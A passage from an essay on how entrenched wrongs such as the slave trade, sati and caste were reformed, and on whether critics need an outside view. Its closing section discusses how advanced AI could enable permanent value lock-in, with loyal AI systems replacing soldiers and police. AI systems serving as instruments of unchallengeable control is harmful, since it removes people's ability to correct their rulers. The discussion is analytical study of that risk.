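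In 1785 Cambridge University held an essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson, a student who knew almost nothing about the subject, entered hoping to win a prize. He saw an advertisement for Benezet's book, bought it in London and, by his own account, found in it almost everything he needed. His essay won, and on his way back to London he got off his horse in Hertfordshire, unable to stop thinking that if the essay was true, somebody ought to end the slave trade. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, calls Clarkson the most important person in the English movement from beginning to end.

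Benezet had already helped Granville Sharp, a government clerk who taught himself law to defend Black people in England against their former owners. Sharp used a tract by Benezet in his first legal battle, in 1767, according to Quakers in the World's *Anthony Benezet*. Sharp's later cases led to a 1772 ruling that James Somerset's enslaver could not force him to leave England. John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, used Benezet's book on Guinea as the first half of his 1774 tract. Brycchan Carey's *Anthony Benezet (1713-1784)* says more cautiously that Sharp and Wesley imitated the book "to a certain extent". In *Benezet's Most Explicit Influence*, Brendlinger (2007) sees the three men as Benezet's channels to the law courts, the evangelical churches and Parliament.

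Arguments also travelled in the other direction. Benezet quoted Scottish philosophers, and his book on Guinea contains an extract from a treatise by Sharp. When a London publisher reprinted the book in 1772, some of the arguments that reached British readers from Philadelphia had originally come from Britain.

Most Britons already sensed that slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. Brown compares this to the way many people now live with what they know about meat. Benezet supplied details about the slave trade that made it harder to ignore.

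The Quakers of Pennsylvania also provided an example. Many had owned slaves, but because they had no fixed creed, members who thought slaveholding un-Quaker could argue against it. Giving up slaves became a test of purity. In 1758 the Philadelphia Quakers began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves, and in 1776 they decided to expel those who would not free their slaves. British Quakers, encouraged by Philadelphia, petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783. Nine of the twelve founders of the London abolition committee of 1787 were Quakers.

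It is debatable whether any of this was foreign. Pennsylvania was a British colony when Benezet wrote his book, so he and Sharp were subjects of the same king. Benezet became a foreigner only when the United States became independent, shortly before his death in 1784.

### Two African authors in London

Ottobah Cugoano was about thirteen when kidnappers seized him in what is now Ghana. He was a slave in Grenada before his owner brought him to England in 1772. His *Thoughts and Sentiments on the Evil of Slavery* (1787) demanded an end to slavery as well as the slave trade. He also proposed that Britain send warships to the African coast to stop the slavers, which the Navy began to do in 1808.

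His friend Olaudah Equiano had bought his own freedom in 1766. In 1783 Equiano told Sharp about the *Zong*, a ship whose crew had thrown more than 130 Africans into the sea so that the owners could claim insurance, and Sharp made the case public. Equiano's 1789 autobiography went through nine editions in his lifetime, and he promoted it on tours of Britain and Ireland. In it he describes his capture in West Africa as a child and the voyage across the Atlantic. Some historians doubt that part of the story because two early documents give his birthplace as South Carolina, though none dispute that he had been a slave.

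The campaign used these men's suffering more readily than their proposals. Its leaders attacked only the slave trade and mostly expected slavery to decline once the supply of captives stopped. Brown says none of the abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves, a point he thinks his own book neglected. The abolitionists could have read Cugoano, who had asked for much more than an end to the trade in the year the committee was founded.

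Most Londoners would have called both authors foreigners. But as former slaves in the colonies, they belonged to the society that practised slavery at least as much as Clarkson did.

### A lost war and a slave revolt

If Brown is right, the American Revolution did more for British abolition than any book. In *Moral Capital* (2006), he links the shift from antislavery feeling to action to the anxiety about empire and nation that the war caused in Britain. Until then, nearly everyone with power in the empire had gained from keeping quiet about slavery. During the quarrel over American rights, colonists blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters for slavery. Very little changed at first, but both sides had now publicly acknowledged wrongdoing.

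Brown says that the Revolution created the conditions for the movement, but he does not claim that it caused the movement. He doubts that London could have interfered with slavery in an undivided empire. American colonists had revolted over a tea act that lowered the duty on tea, so they would hardly have accepted rules about how to treat their slaves. This argument is convincing for plantation slavery but a little less so for the slave trade. Parliament might have restricted the trade without telling planters how to run their estates, though they would certainly have fought that too.

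The second shock came in August 1791, when enslaved people rose in Saint-Domingue, the richest French colony in the Caribbean. They forced French officials there to free them, and France abolished slavery in all its colonies in 1794. Saint-Domingue became independent as Haiti in 1804. British defenders of the slave trade blamed the revolt on abolitionist talk. Clarkson answered that the trade itself caused revolts, because it filled the islands with people who had recently been free.

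In the 1790s, the first argument probably hurt the campaign more than the second helped it. The balance shifted after Haiti's independence. Britain had lost thousands of soldiers in a five-year attempt to conquer the colony and keep its people in slavery. Even members of Parliament who cared little about Africans could see the danger of shipping more captives to Jamaica. It is hard to say how many votes this changed in 1807.

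Haiti is also hard to reconcile with Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. The people of Saint-Domingue abolished slavery thirteen years before Britain ended even its slave trade, and they had to fight the British army to preserve abolition.

### What was British about it

The mass campaign had no foreign model of comparable size. In 1788 Parliament received about a hundred petitions against the slave trade, and the one from Manchester had more than 10,000 signatures. In 1792 it received 519, with about 390,000 signatures in total. The House of Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled, and Parliament did not abolish the trade until 1807.

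The committee was also very good at publicity. Josiah Wedgwood's pottery made its seal, a kneeling man in chains, which soon appeared on medallions, jewellery and snuffboxes. A diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* showed 454 people packed into the hold, and Clarkson wrote that it made "an instantaneous impression of horror" on everyone who saw it. The boycott of slave-grown sugar had an American precedent, since the colonists had boycotted British goods before the Revolution. But newspapers, public meetings and petitioning were already part of British life, and the campaign could use them without a foreign government's permission.

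### Jotirao Phule and the kingdom of Bali

*How Ideas Spread*, a 2004 article by the political scientist Amitav Acharya, describes how local people remake a foreign idea to fit what they already believe, a process he calls "localization". They choose the parts that suit them, graft these onto an older local belief and discard the rest. His main examples are Southeast Asian governments dealing with international rules on security, but he took the approach from historians of the region's early kingdoms, whose rulers had picked what they wanted from Indian religion. Unlike activists who use the boomerang pattern, these rulers borrowed foreign ideas without relying on foreign power.

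Jotirao Phule, a local reformer who drew on foreign ideas, came from a caste of gardeners in western India that Brahmins ranked among the lowest class, the Shudras. According to the biographical sketch in *Slavery* (1991), P. G. Patil's English translation of Phule's best-known book, he attended a Scottish mission school in Poona, and Paine's *Rights of Man* greatly influenced him and a Brahmin friend. In 1848 the relatives of another Brahmin friend insulted him for joining a wedding procession. Paine had argued that everyone is born with equal rights and that a hereditary ruler makes no more sense than a hereditary mathematician, and Phule applied this argument to hereditary priests.

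An American missionary who ran a girls' school told Jyotirao Phule that educated men should teach their wives. He taught his wife, Savitribai, and in 1848 opened a girls' school where she became the teacher, although people threw stones at her on her way to work.

Phule published *Gulamgiri* ("Slavery") in Marathi in 1873. He dedicated it to "the good people of the United States", who had abolished slavery eight years earlier, and hoped his countrymen would follow their example in freeing the Shudras from the Brahmins. Round Table India lists *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel against American slavery, among the books he mentioned in his writings.

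The comparison with America let Phule describe caste as something that people had made and could abolish. He thought the Shudras had suffered as much as American slaves, and even more under the Peshwas, who were Brahmins. Roy had based his case against sati on Manu's laws, but Phule quoted those laws to discredit them. He pointed out that a Brahmin who killed a Shudra could atone with the same fast as for killing a cat, a frog or a lizard. He also asked which part of the god Brahma's body the English had come from, since Manu derived the four classes from its mouth, arms, thighs and feet.

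Phule worked the foreign material into a legend that villagers already knew. In it the god Vishnu, disguised as a dwarf, tricks the good king Bali out of his kingdom. At the festival of Dussehra, Shudra women still welcomed their men home with the wish that troubles should go "and the kingdom of Bali come". In Phule's version, Bali is the champion of India's original inhabitants, the dwarf is a Brahmin invader, and Jesus is a second Bali, whom Thomas Paine's ancestors accepted. Phule had attended a mission school and must have noticed that the women's greeting resembled the Lord's Prayer.

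European scholars had concluded that the Brahmins' ancestors came from outside India because Sanskrit resembles Persian and the European languages. Phule used this to call the Brahmins foreigners and caste a foreign import, which made it harder to dismiss him for borrowing ideas from abroad. His history is poorly supported. Speakers of an early form of Sanskrit probably did migrate into India, but there is little evidence that Brahmins conquered the country as a group, and caste developed over many centuries after the migration.

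Phule also borrowed selectively. Paine wanted to abolish the British monarchy, but Phule thanked Providence for British rule, and members of the society he founded in 1873 pledged loyalty to the empire. One reason was that the British did not enforce Manu's penalties. He was less careful about America, writing that slaves there had resisted the people who tried to free them, as he thought Shudras did, although about 180,000 Black soldiers had fought for the Union.

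Acharya thinks localization is most likely when a foreign idea can strengthen existing institutions without replacing them. That fits reformers who appealed to scripture better than it fits Phule, who wanted to replace the institution. He could still localize Paine because there was more than one local tradition. Low-caste villagers had the story of Bali. Phule and his friends had also read the medieval poet Kabir, who mocked Brahmins, and a Sanskrit text that blamed caste for the Hindus' misfortunes.

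### Ambedkar between Dewey and the Buddha

Bhimrao Ambedkar, who regarded Phule as one of his masters, belonged to the Mahars, a caste that other Hindus treated as untouchable. He studied at Columbia University in New York from 1913 to 1916 and attended Dewey's classes there. He later chaired the committee that drafted the constitution of independent India, which abolished untouchability.

Ambedkar's fullest attack on caste is *Annihilation of Caste* (1936), which the Indian government prints in his *Writings and Speeches*. He wrote it as a speech for a Hindu reform society in Lahore, which cancelled the event when he refused to change the text. He answers the excuse that every society has exclusive groups by asking how many interests the groups consciously share and how freely they deal with one another. These questions come almost word for word from Dewey's *Democracy and Education* (1916),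 which uses them to show what is wrong with a gang of criminals.

Ambedkar then adds his own question, whether a group's exclusiveness is a matter of custom or of religion. Dewey's questions can be used to criticize any closed group, but Ambedkar wants to know why Hindus find caste so hard to give up. He answers that they observe it because they are devout, so dinners and marriages between castes will stay rare until Hindus stop believing in the Shastras, the sacred law books.

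Ambedkar broke with the method of Roy and Vidyasagar. He told the reformers that it was no use arguing that people had misread the Shastras. "What matters is how the Shastras have been understood by the people," he wrote. Bentinck had concluded more or less the same about sati.

In *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studies people who translate international ideas about women's rights into local terms. She calls this "vernacularization", after the shift in Europe from Latin to everyday languages. Her translators face a problem that Ambedkar had seen: people accept a foreign idea only if it resembles local beliefs, but if the resemblance is too close, the idea no longer challenges those beliefs. They can also be accused of working for the other side, as Roy was when an Indian minister called him a British agent.

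Dewey had a lasting influence on Ambedkar. Scott Stroud writes in Forward Press that Ambedkar kept buying and annotating Dewey's books long after he left America. Stroud's *The Evolution of Pragmatism in India* (2023) also shows where Ambedkar resisted Dewey and developed his own approach. Cabrera (2023), reviewing the book, finds the case for Dewey's influence persuasive, though E3W's review points out that Dewey was not Ambedkar's only influence.

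Yet Ambedkar increasingly traced his principles to Indian sources. In *Annihilation of Caste* he told Hindus that they might not need to borrow liberty, equality and fraternity from abroad, since he had heard that the Upanishads contained similar principles. Indian History Collective's *Annihilation of Caste* notes that he claimed no authority on the subject. He was more certain by 1954, when he denied in a radio talk, reprinted in *Dr. B.R. Ambedkar and His Egalitarian Revolution* (1979), that he had taken the three words from the French Revolution and said, "I have derived them from the teachings of my Master, the Buddha."

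This is hard to accept as a history of the slogan, which is French and which he had used for years. It is more plausible as an account of why he believed in it, since he had received a Marathi life of the Buddha as a schoolboy, before he heard of Dewey. He also ranked the words differently. He thought law could only partly protect liberty and equality, so the real safeguard was fraternity, which he considered another name for religion.

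Ambedkar made a similar claim about parliaments. *Buddhist Roots of Ambedkar's Judicial Philosophy* quotes him as saying that the early Buddhist monastic orders had motions, quorums, ballots and even whips. Early monastic rules do describe formal motions and votes, but it is a stretch to say that the monks knew all the rules of a modern parliament.

In October 1956 Ambedkar became a Buddhist at Nagpur, along with several hundred thousand followers. In a speech hosted online by Fran Pritchett, he compared them to the Nag people, who he said had been enemies of the Aryans and had spread the Buddha's teaching across India. Phule had used King Bali in much the same way. But Buddhism had largely died out in India centuries earlier, and British officials did much to recover it by deciphering inscriptions and excavating monasteries, so even Ambedkar's most Indian source reached him partly through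 foreigners.

### When a borrowing matters

The obvious objection is that nearly every idea has a foreign ancestor. British abolitionists quoted a Bible that came from the Middle East. A writer for Round Table India goes further, arguing that the values of the French Revolution are not really Western, because Buddhism and other Indian traditions contained the beginnings of them. If one foreign ancestor makes a reform partly external, then nearly every reform is partly external and the term is of little use.

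A stricter test is to ask what the campaign would have lacked without the foreign contact. It might have lacked a premise of its argument, a method of campaigning, or an example showing that people could give up the practice and manage without it. To apply the test, one checks whether a substitute was available at home at about the same time.

| Contact | What it supplied | Substitute at home |
|---|---|---|
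| Benezet's books | Premise: the facts of the trade | Scattered: sailors and merchants knew them |
| Equiano and Cugoano | Premise: what slavery was like for its victims | Hardly any |
| Pennsylvania's Quakers | Proof that slaveholders could free their slaves | None as well known |
| Paine | Premise: equal rights from birth | Partial: Kabir had rejected caste |
| Mission schools | Method: teaching girls | Very little |
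| American abolition | Proof that a whole country could end slavery | None on that scale |
| Dewey | Premise: a test for a good society | Partial: Buddhist ideas of equality |

Dewey influenced Ambedkar less than the annotated books might suggest. Ambedkar could draw on the Buddha, Phule and his own experience of untouchability, and he would very probably have attacked caste without going to Columbia. Dewey helped him put the case more sharply to educated readers. Paine seems to have influenced Phule more than Dewey influenced Ambedkar. Kabir's teaching that God did not care about caste did not imply that a government owed anything to the low-born. Phule argued that the government did have obligations to them, and complained that peasants paid most of the taxes while the state spent the money on colleges for the upper castes.

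Among the earlier cases, the pledge against footbinding clearly counts as a foreign contribution, since no Chinese substitute is known. Most of Roy's scriptural argument does not count, because it drew on Hindu sources.

The American Revolution also fails the test, although according to Brown the British campaign might not have happened without it. The Revolution gave the British no premise they lacked and no proof that abolition would work, but it changed who benefited from staying silent about slavery. So the test can identify important borrowings, but a campaign may depend on a foreign event without borrowing anything from it.

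Any such test relies on a counterfactual, and Brown is wary of those. He says that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one, and nobody can know how it would have gone. Checking whether a substitute was available is easier than reconstructing that other history, because historians can search earlier books and campaigns. Often the answer will be that the reform would have come later, though how much later is usually a guess.

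A campaign can borrow a premise, a method, or proof that its reform is feasible, and the proof seems the hardest to produce at home. A person can arrive at a premise alone, as Che Ruoshui did about footbinding, and someone may invent a method. But to show that people can give up a practice without ruin, some group has to have tried giving it up. That group does not have to be foreign. The Philadelphia Quakers were still British subjects when they began to act against slave-dealing members in 1758, and they could try this because they were free to run their own community differently from their neighbours.

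## Whether moral criticism needs a view from outside

The Chinese scholar Che Ruoshui objected to footbinding six centuries before any foreigner campaigned against it, so some people can recognize the cruelty of a custom they grew up with. Most people, including clever and kind ones, seem not to. Some philosophers think the remedy is to ask outsiders for their opinion. Others put more trust in critics who belong to the society, or in the people the custom hurts.

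### Infanticide in Athens

Parents in ancient Greece could leave an unwanted newborn outdoors to die. The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), tries to explain why even the Athenians allowed this. He thinks the practice began when people were so poor that a parent often could not feed both himself and a child, and he is willing to excuse it under those conditions. The Athenians of Plato's time were no longer that poor, but by then they were used to the practice. Aristotle thought that magistrates should sometimes encourage it, and Smith says that "the humane Plato" agreed. Although both men were moral philosophers, they found reasons to defend what their neighbours already did.

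Smith's explanation has two premises. The first is that people judge an act partly by how familiar it is, so those who grow up among cruelty lose their sense of its "dreadful enormity". Roy said much the same of Bengalis who had watched widows burn since childhood. The second premise is that custom can warp moral feelings but cannot destroy them. Smith thinks no amount of habit would reconcile anyone to the conduct of the emperor Nero.

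Without the second premise, strangers could not help much. If custom had entirely destroyed the Athenians' pity for babies, a visitor's appeal to it would have failed. But if some pity survived, an Athenian might have felt it without a visitor.

### What distant observers can add

The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2009), in *The Idea of Justice*, uses Smith's example against the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls proposed that fair rules for a society are those its members would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or position. A man who might turn out to be poor has no reason to favour the rich. Sen calls this "closed" impartiality, because only members of the society take part. Behind the veil, they do not know what each of them stands to gain, but they still hold the beliefs they all share.

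Reasoning behind a veil of ignorance might not have led all Bengalis to reject widow burning. The chance of turning out to be a widow would have given them an excellent reason to reject it. But some sincerely believed that burning earned a widow thirty-five million years in heaven, and they might have accepted the risk. Their choice would have been a terrible mistake even if it was perfectly fair between husbands and wives.

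Sen prefers "open" impartiality, which also consults people elsewhere but does not let them decide the matter. Their opinions may turn out to be worthless, but they may know something that the members do not. The Athenians, he says, had no experience of societies that managed well without infanticide. His second example is a society that discourages girls from studying science. People there correctly observe that few women are scientists, but wrongly conclude that women have no gift for the subject. Looking at a country that educates girls in science would correct their mistake.

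Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, replies that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for outside opinion. Sen accepts that Rawls was not parochial and objects only to his procedure. His objection is a good one, since Rawls asks readers to imagine a society with no relations to any other in order to avoid "distracting details". Sen counts what other societies have learned among the things a fair chooser most needs to know.

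People also demand closed impartiality in real disputes. Sen recalls that Afghanistan's Taliban rulers, before the American invasion, insisted that only Islamic clerics could try Osama bin Laden. The Hindus who petitioned against the sati ban similarly said that only pandits and Brahmins of holy life should interpret the sacred books. Such judges might have treated every party equally, but they were unlikely to question the beliefs that qualified them to judge.

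Still, outside knowledge is less necessary and less powerful than these examples suggest. Kashinath, Roy's orthodox opponent, made the mistake about women that Sen describes, and Roy corrected it without needing a foreign example. Greek writers later reported that the Egyptians raised all their children, but many Greeks went on abandoning theirs.

Smith's own impartial spectator was mostly imaginary, a "man within" through whose eyes people can try to see their own conduct. *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account of public reasoning* argues that Sen's spectator is closer to what Smith called the "man without", a real onlooker. People can imagine a stranger even in a society that no one visits, but the imagined stranger knows only what they know. Smith saw this problem, and in a passage that Sen quotes, he says that the man within often needs a real spectator to wake him.

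### The critic who belongs

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer (1985), in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, thinks that philosophers exaggerate how far a critic has to stand from the society being criticized. He starts from the premise that people, including rulers, want to justify themselves to one another. Rulers can't say that they rule for their own benefit, so they have to appeal to standards that their subjects also accept, and they then fail to meet those standards. A critic can therefore use the society's own standards against it. For instance, when the French middle classes demanded equality, they meant equality before the law and careers open to talent. Radicals later asked why equality did not apply to wages.

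His main example is the prophet Amos, who attacked the rich of Israel in the eighth century BCE. Amos accused them of lying down beside the altars on clothes they had taken as security for loans. His listeners had to know a law in Exodus to see what was wrong with this. A lender who took a poor man's cloak had to return it by sunset, because the man had nothing else to sleep in. A foreigner who didn't know the law might have seen only people resting on cloaks.

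Walzer contrasts Amos with Jonah, whom God sent to the foreign city of Nineveh. Jonah knew nothing of its laws or history, so his whole message was that the city would fall in forty days. A critic in Jonah's position can appeal only to a "minimal code", the few prohibitions on murder and cruelty that nearly all societies share. Amos could say much more because he belonged to the society he criticized.

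The Ninevites repented after Jonah's warning, and Walzer admits that none of Israel's own prophets had that kind of success. He treats this as an irony of the story and moves on, but it matters for the sati ban. Bentinck too had a short message backed by the threat of punishment. He got a change in the law that Roy, who knew Hindu texts far better, could not have got from his fellow Hindus.

Walzer would reply that force does harm of its own. A critic who shares no values with his audience has trouble persuading it and is tempted to compel it. His example is the Bolsheviks, who came back from Western exile with a theory that had no Russian roots and governed the country as if they had conquered it. The distance a critic needs, in his view, is from power, and it "is measured in inches".

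The American philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, also holds that people can find the means to criticise their society within it. She thinks philosophers should learn about justice from social movements, ranging from abolitionism to #MeToo. She quotes Walzer's view that moral progress depends less on new principles than on applying old ones to people who had been left out. In earlier work she doubted that custom blinds people, and argued that they often choose not to know what they could easily find out. That argument seems truer of eighteenth-century Britons, most of whom sensed that the slave trade was wrong, than of Smith's Athenians.

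Both of them face a serious difficulty, because a society's values may be part of the problem. Roy's appeal to the ascetic ideal left widows with a lifetime of fasting, though Vidyasagar's verse on remarriage suggests that Hindu tradition offered more than Roy used. Even Ambedkar, who gave up on the Hindu law books, turned to Buddhism. This partly supports Walzer, since Buddhism is also an Indian tradition. Walzer doubts that any whole society is so closed that its critics have nothing to work with. He thinks small, isolated communities such as the Amish come closest, and their critics can appeal to the wider religion or country around them.

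### Roy and the missionaries

Roy's enemies saw him as the sort of critic Walzer distrusts. In his lectures, Walzer describes an "imperial judge" who applies foreign principles to a backward colony, and adds that this judge may be a native, such as "a westernized and Anglophile Indian". Roy mixed with Europeans, and the orthodox petitioners complained that reformers like him ate forbidden food with them. But Walzer lets a critic learn abroad if he connects what he has learned to local principles, and Roy argued from Manu and the Gita. Roy fits less well with the Talmud's advice, which Walzer quotes with approval, never to seek "the intimacy of public officials".

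Sen can cite Roy too, because Roy's Persian and Arabic learning gave him something to compare Hindu practice with. There is no real conflict, since comparison may explain how Roy came to doubt the custom, while his command of Hindu scripture explains how he could argue about it with pandits. Neither won him majority support, and Kashinath, who was as well connected as Roy, used many of the same texts to defend the custom.

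The missionaries had the distance that Roy lacked, but they were still prejudiced. Smith repeats an observation by the French Jesuit Claude Buffier about peoples in North America who pressed their children's heads between boards until they were almost square. Europeans were appalled, and some missionaries blamed the practice for what they took to be these peoples' stupidity. Yet for most of a century, European women had squeezed their bodies into a similar shape, although this was known to cause disease. Smith agrees with the point, but in the same part of his book he writes that "savages" are all liars.

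The British who condemned widow burning had a similar blind spot. Until 1790, three years before the missionary William Carey reached Bengal, the legal penalty in England for a woman who murdered her husband was burning, though the executioner usually strangled her first. In the seventeenth century, Europeans had been as likely to admire a sati as to condemn her. European opinion had changed by Carey's time, and foreignness alone cannot explain his condemnation, because the earlier Europeans were just as foreign to Hindu society.

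Sen's proposal has a problem because outsiders disagree with one another, and someone has to decide which of them to believe. He can reasonably answer that people should weigh what outsiders say but need not obey it. But then the members of the society have to weigh it using the beliefs they already have.

Missionaries could also be right to condemn a custom and still use that judgment for bad ends. The sixteenth-century Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria argued that it was lawful to protect the victims of human sacrifice in Central America, because nobody can give another person the right to kill him. Bentinck's regulation of 1829 rested on much the same principle, since a widow's consent was no defence under it. Walzer thinks the Spaniards may well have been right to oppose the sacrifices, but that in practice their argument served mainly to justify conquest.

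A missionary did not need Sanskrit to see that it was wrong to throw a screaming girl back onto a fire, because the minimal code covers that. The code is much less useful for judging who eats last in a Bengali household, or for understanding why a young widow might prefer the fire to another forty years there. Roy wrote about these things because he knew such households.

### Power and the people nobody asked

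Foreign missionaries, British officials and Bengali pandits argued about widows for decades, but Mani found that hardly anyone asked the widows. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) argues that such omissions matter because people use moral principles to settle conflicts, and those with power tend to settle them in their own favour, even when they are sincere. If she is right, a foreigner is not necessarily a better judge than a local, since a powerful man from abroad may share the prejudices of powerful local men.

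Her evidence comes from slavery. American abolitionists told slaveholders to treat others as they would want to be treated, but this had little effect on churchgoers who already knew the rule. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* retells her example of John Newton, a deeply religious English slave-ship captain who had no scruples about the trade. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously.

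Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, expects prejudice to give way more easily when everyone affected can help try out a new arrangement and say how it is working. After emancipation, people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to work out what free labour would mean. Former slaves fought over the terms on which they would work, and she thinks their resistance was critical to how people came to understand freedom. If former owners had decided those terms alone, they would probably have granted much less freedom.

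Several of the Indian and British reforms support her view. Cugoano had been a slave, and the women doctors had treated injured child wives. They asked for more than the men in charge of the reforms did.

Other evidence counts against her. The slave revolts that 80,000 Hours mentions in many earlier civilisations led to no lasting campaign against slavery, perhaps because masters usually crushed them before anyone had to listen. The women who had suffered most from footbinding were powerless as girls, but they passed the custom on once they had power over their own daughters. Few of them are known to have campaigned against it before the 1890s.

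Sati was an especially hard custom for its victims to contest, because it killed them. Asking widows beforehand would not have been a reliable test either, even if nobody had drugged or threatened them. Sen gives a modern example. Among the Indian states, Kerala has by far the longest life expectancy and the most reported illness, while Bihar and Uttar Pradesh have very short life expectancy and remarkably little reported illness. People who have never known good health may not realise how ill they are. Similarly, a girl brought up to look forward to the pyre might sincerely tell a magistrate that she wanted to burn.

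In the missionary story, the pregnant widow gave up her plan to burn while staying with her own parents. She had moved to a house where people wanted her to live, without changing her religion or meeting a foreign philosopher. This is a single story from a partisan newspaper, but it suggests that someone can get enough distance to judge a custom by moving to her parents' house.

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) asks how people can know that a moral change was an improvement without assuming that their present views are correct. She answers that they can look at how the change came about. If it came from reducing bias or from trying out a new way of living, there is reason to trust it. The ban of 1829 does rather badly on that test, because Bentinck consulted forty-nine army officers and no widows, and he acted when it was safe. Yet the ban was surely right. A good process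 is evidence that a society has learned something, but a government can also do the right thing after a bad process.

### Two islands

Two imaginary islands have the same custom. Every winter, each family sends its youngest child over seven to keep a fire burning on the headland, and some of the children freeze to death. The islanders love their children, but they believe the fishing boats could not find the harbour without the fires.

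No ship has ever reached the first island, but its people can say what they like. On the second island, the governor punishes anyone who criticises the custom, but foreign ships call every month, and the sailors talk freely about their own harbours, where a bell does the same job. The sailors have no power over the island and no wish to interfere.

How each island would fare depends on what keeps the custom going.

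| What keeps the custom going | First island: argument, no contact | Second island: contact, no dissent |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief that the boats need the fires | Lasts until somebody dares to test it | Sailors refute it, but only in private |
| A failure to apply the island's own values | Critics point out that no child may fish in winter | People notice and keep quiet |
| Profit for the powerful, if the governor sells the firewood | Former fire-keepers and their parents can accuse him | Nothing changes while he profits |
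| Complete acceptance, even by the children | May last indefinitely | The sailors' horror may reach the governor |

On the second island, the custom could continue even if everyone stopped believing in the fires. People who can't speak openly don't know that their neighbours have doubts too, so each family goes on sending a child. The governor could abolish the custom in an afternoon if a sailor persuaded him. But abolition would then depend on one man's conscience and interests, and he is least likely to give up the customs he profits from.

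The first island seems the better bet for most wrongs, but the history of footbinding is a reason not to be too confident. Chinese scholars criticised the custom for centuries, but mothers kept binding their daughters' feet because any family that stopped alone would have suffered for it. Imperial China was not a free society, but its writers could condemn binding. People on the first island might likewise argue about the fires for generations while no crew was willing to sail home in the dark to settle the matter.

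Much would depend on whether one village could put out its own fires for a winter. The Philadelphia Quakers were free to act alone in this way when they gave up their slaves while their neighbours kept theirs. If the village's boats came home, the other islanders would have most of the evidence that a foreign sailor could have given them, and it would come from people they knew. If boats were lost, someone would have to think of guiding them in with a bell instead. The first islanders could imagine what an impartial stranger would say about the fires, as Smith recommends, but the stranger they imagined would know no more about harbour bells than they did.

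## What the history implies for a closed order shaped by AI

On the imaginary island that no ship ever reached, one village could still put out its fires for a winter and let its neighbours see what happened. A closed order, with no independent power outside it, might not allow even that experiment. None of the societies in the historical cases was closed in this sense, so we can't infer directly from them how such an order would treat its own wrongs. But the cases do show what reformers needed, and we can ask how much of that reformers in a closed order would still have.

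### How the world could close

Several writers think advanced AI could make a closed order possible and extremely durable. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, assumes the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It argues that an institution with AGI and unchallenged military and economic power could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years. It claims only that this is feasible and says little about how likely it is.

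Their central term is lock-in. After a lock-in event, some important feature of the world has far fewer likely long-run outcomes than it had before. In global value lock-in, that feature is the values of everyone with power. Lock-in can be good or bad, since a permanent guarantee of basic human rights would count.

Governments have always had to pass their values on to successors who might misunderstand or reject them. An AGI-run institution could store entire minds that knew its values in detail, with copies in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. If a new question came up, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask it. It could also keep its systems away from arguments that might change their minds, even if that stopped all progress in philosophy.

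The essay lists four reasons why past governments did not last and explains how each could disappear.

| Source of change | Example | Why it might stop |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after twelve years | A world government has no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death | A dictator's successor has different views | Medicine ends ageing, or AI systems that do not age take over |
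| New technology | The printing press helped to spread Protestantism | Nothing important is left to invent, or one power is too far ahead for inventions to matter |
| Rebellion | The army joins a coup | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and police |

Foreign intervention here includes influence as well as invasion. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The role of ageing is less clear. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

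William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), adds that AI could concentrate power in one country or coalition, and that even a democratic world government would lose the pressure to change that comes from competitors. He also thinks a government would not need perfect control from the start. Leaders who could secure ten years in power might use them to secure another twenty, and then forty. Seventeen such steps would take them past a million years. They would have about a 42 per cent chance of completing all seventeen if each step had a 95 per cent chance of success, but only about a 2 per cent chance if each had an 80 per cent chance. So their control would have to be very reliable early on or improve quickly.

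The economist Bryan Caplan was worried about permanent tyranny well before the recent advances in AI. In extracts from an essay posted on Econlib (2005), he points out that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long: Germany's ended in military defeat, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks contact with freer countries demoralised the next generation of leaders, but a regime that cut off this contact would have fallen behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would not face this problem because it would have no rivals. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he puts the chance of perpetual totalitarianism within the next thousand years at 5 per cent. 80,000 Hours thinks the chance is much lower, because most long-lasting tyrannies would still end eventually.

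Only one of Caplan's three regimes, Germany's, fell to foreign armies. In the Soviet Union and China, the regime's own officials changed course, and other countries contributed mainly by making these regimes look bad in comparison.

### Two arguments that leave something out

A pessimist could draw this conclusion from the history of reform:

1. Outsiders ended the entrenched wrongs of the past.
2. A closed order has no outsiders.
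3. So a closed order will not correct itself.

An optimist could draw the opposite one:

1. Local reformers ended the entrenched wrongs of the past.
2. A closed order still has local reformers.
3. So a closed order can correct itself.

The pessimist treats foreign enforcement as the only cause of reform. That is roughly right about the authority behind the sati ban, but no foreign power made Britain give up its slave trade, and no foreigner could legislate against footbinding on the Chinese mainland. Nearly every society on record also had neighbours, so foreign contact would appear in the history of almost any reform, whether or not the reform depended on it.

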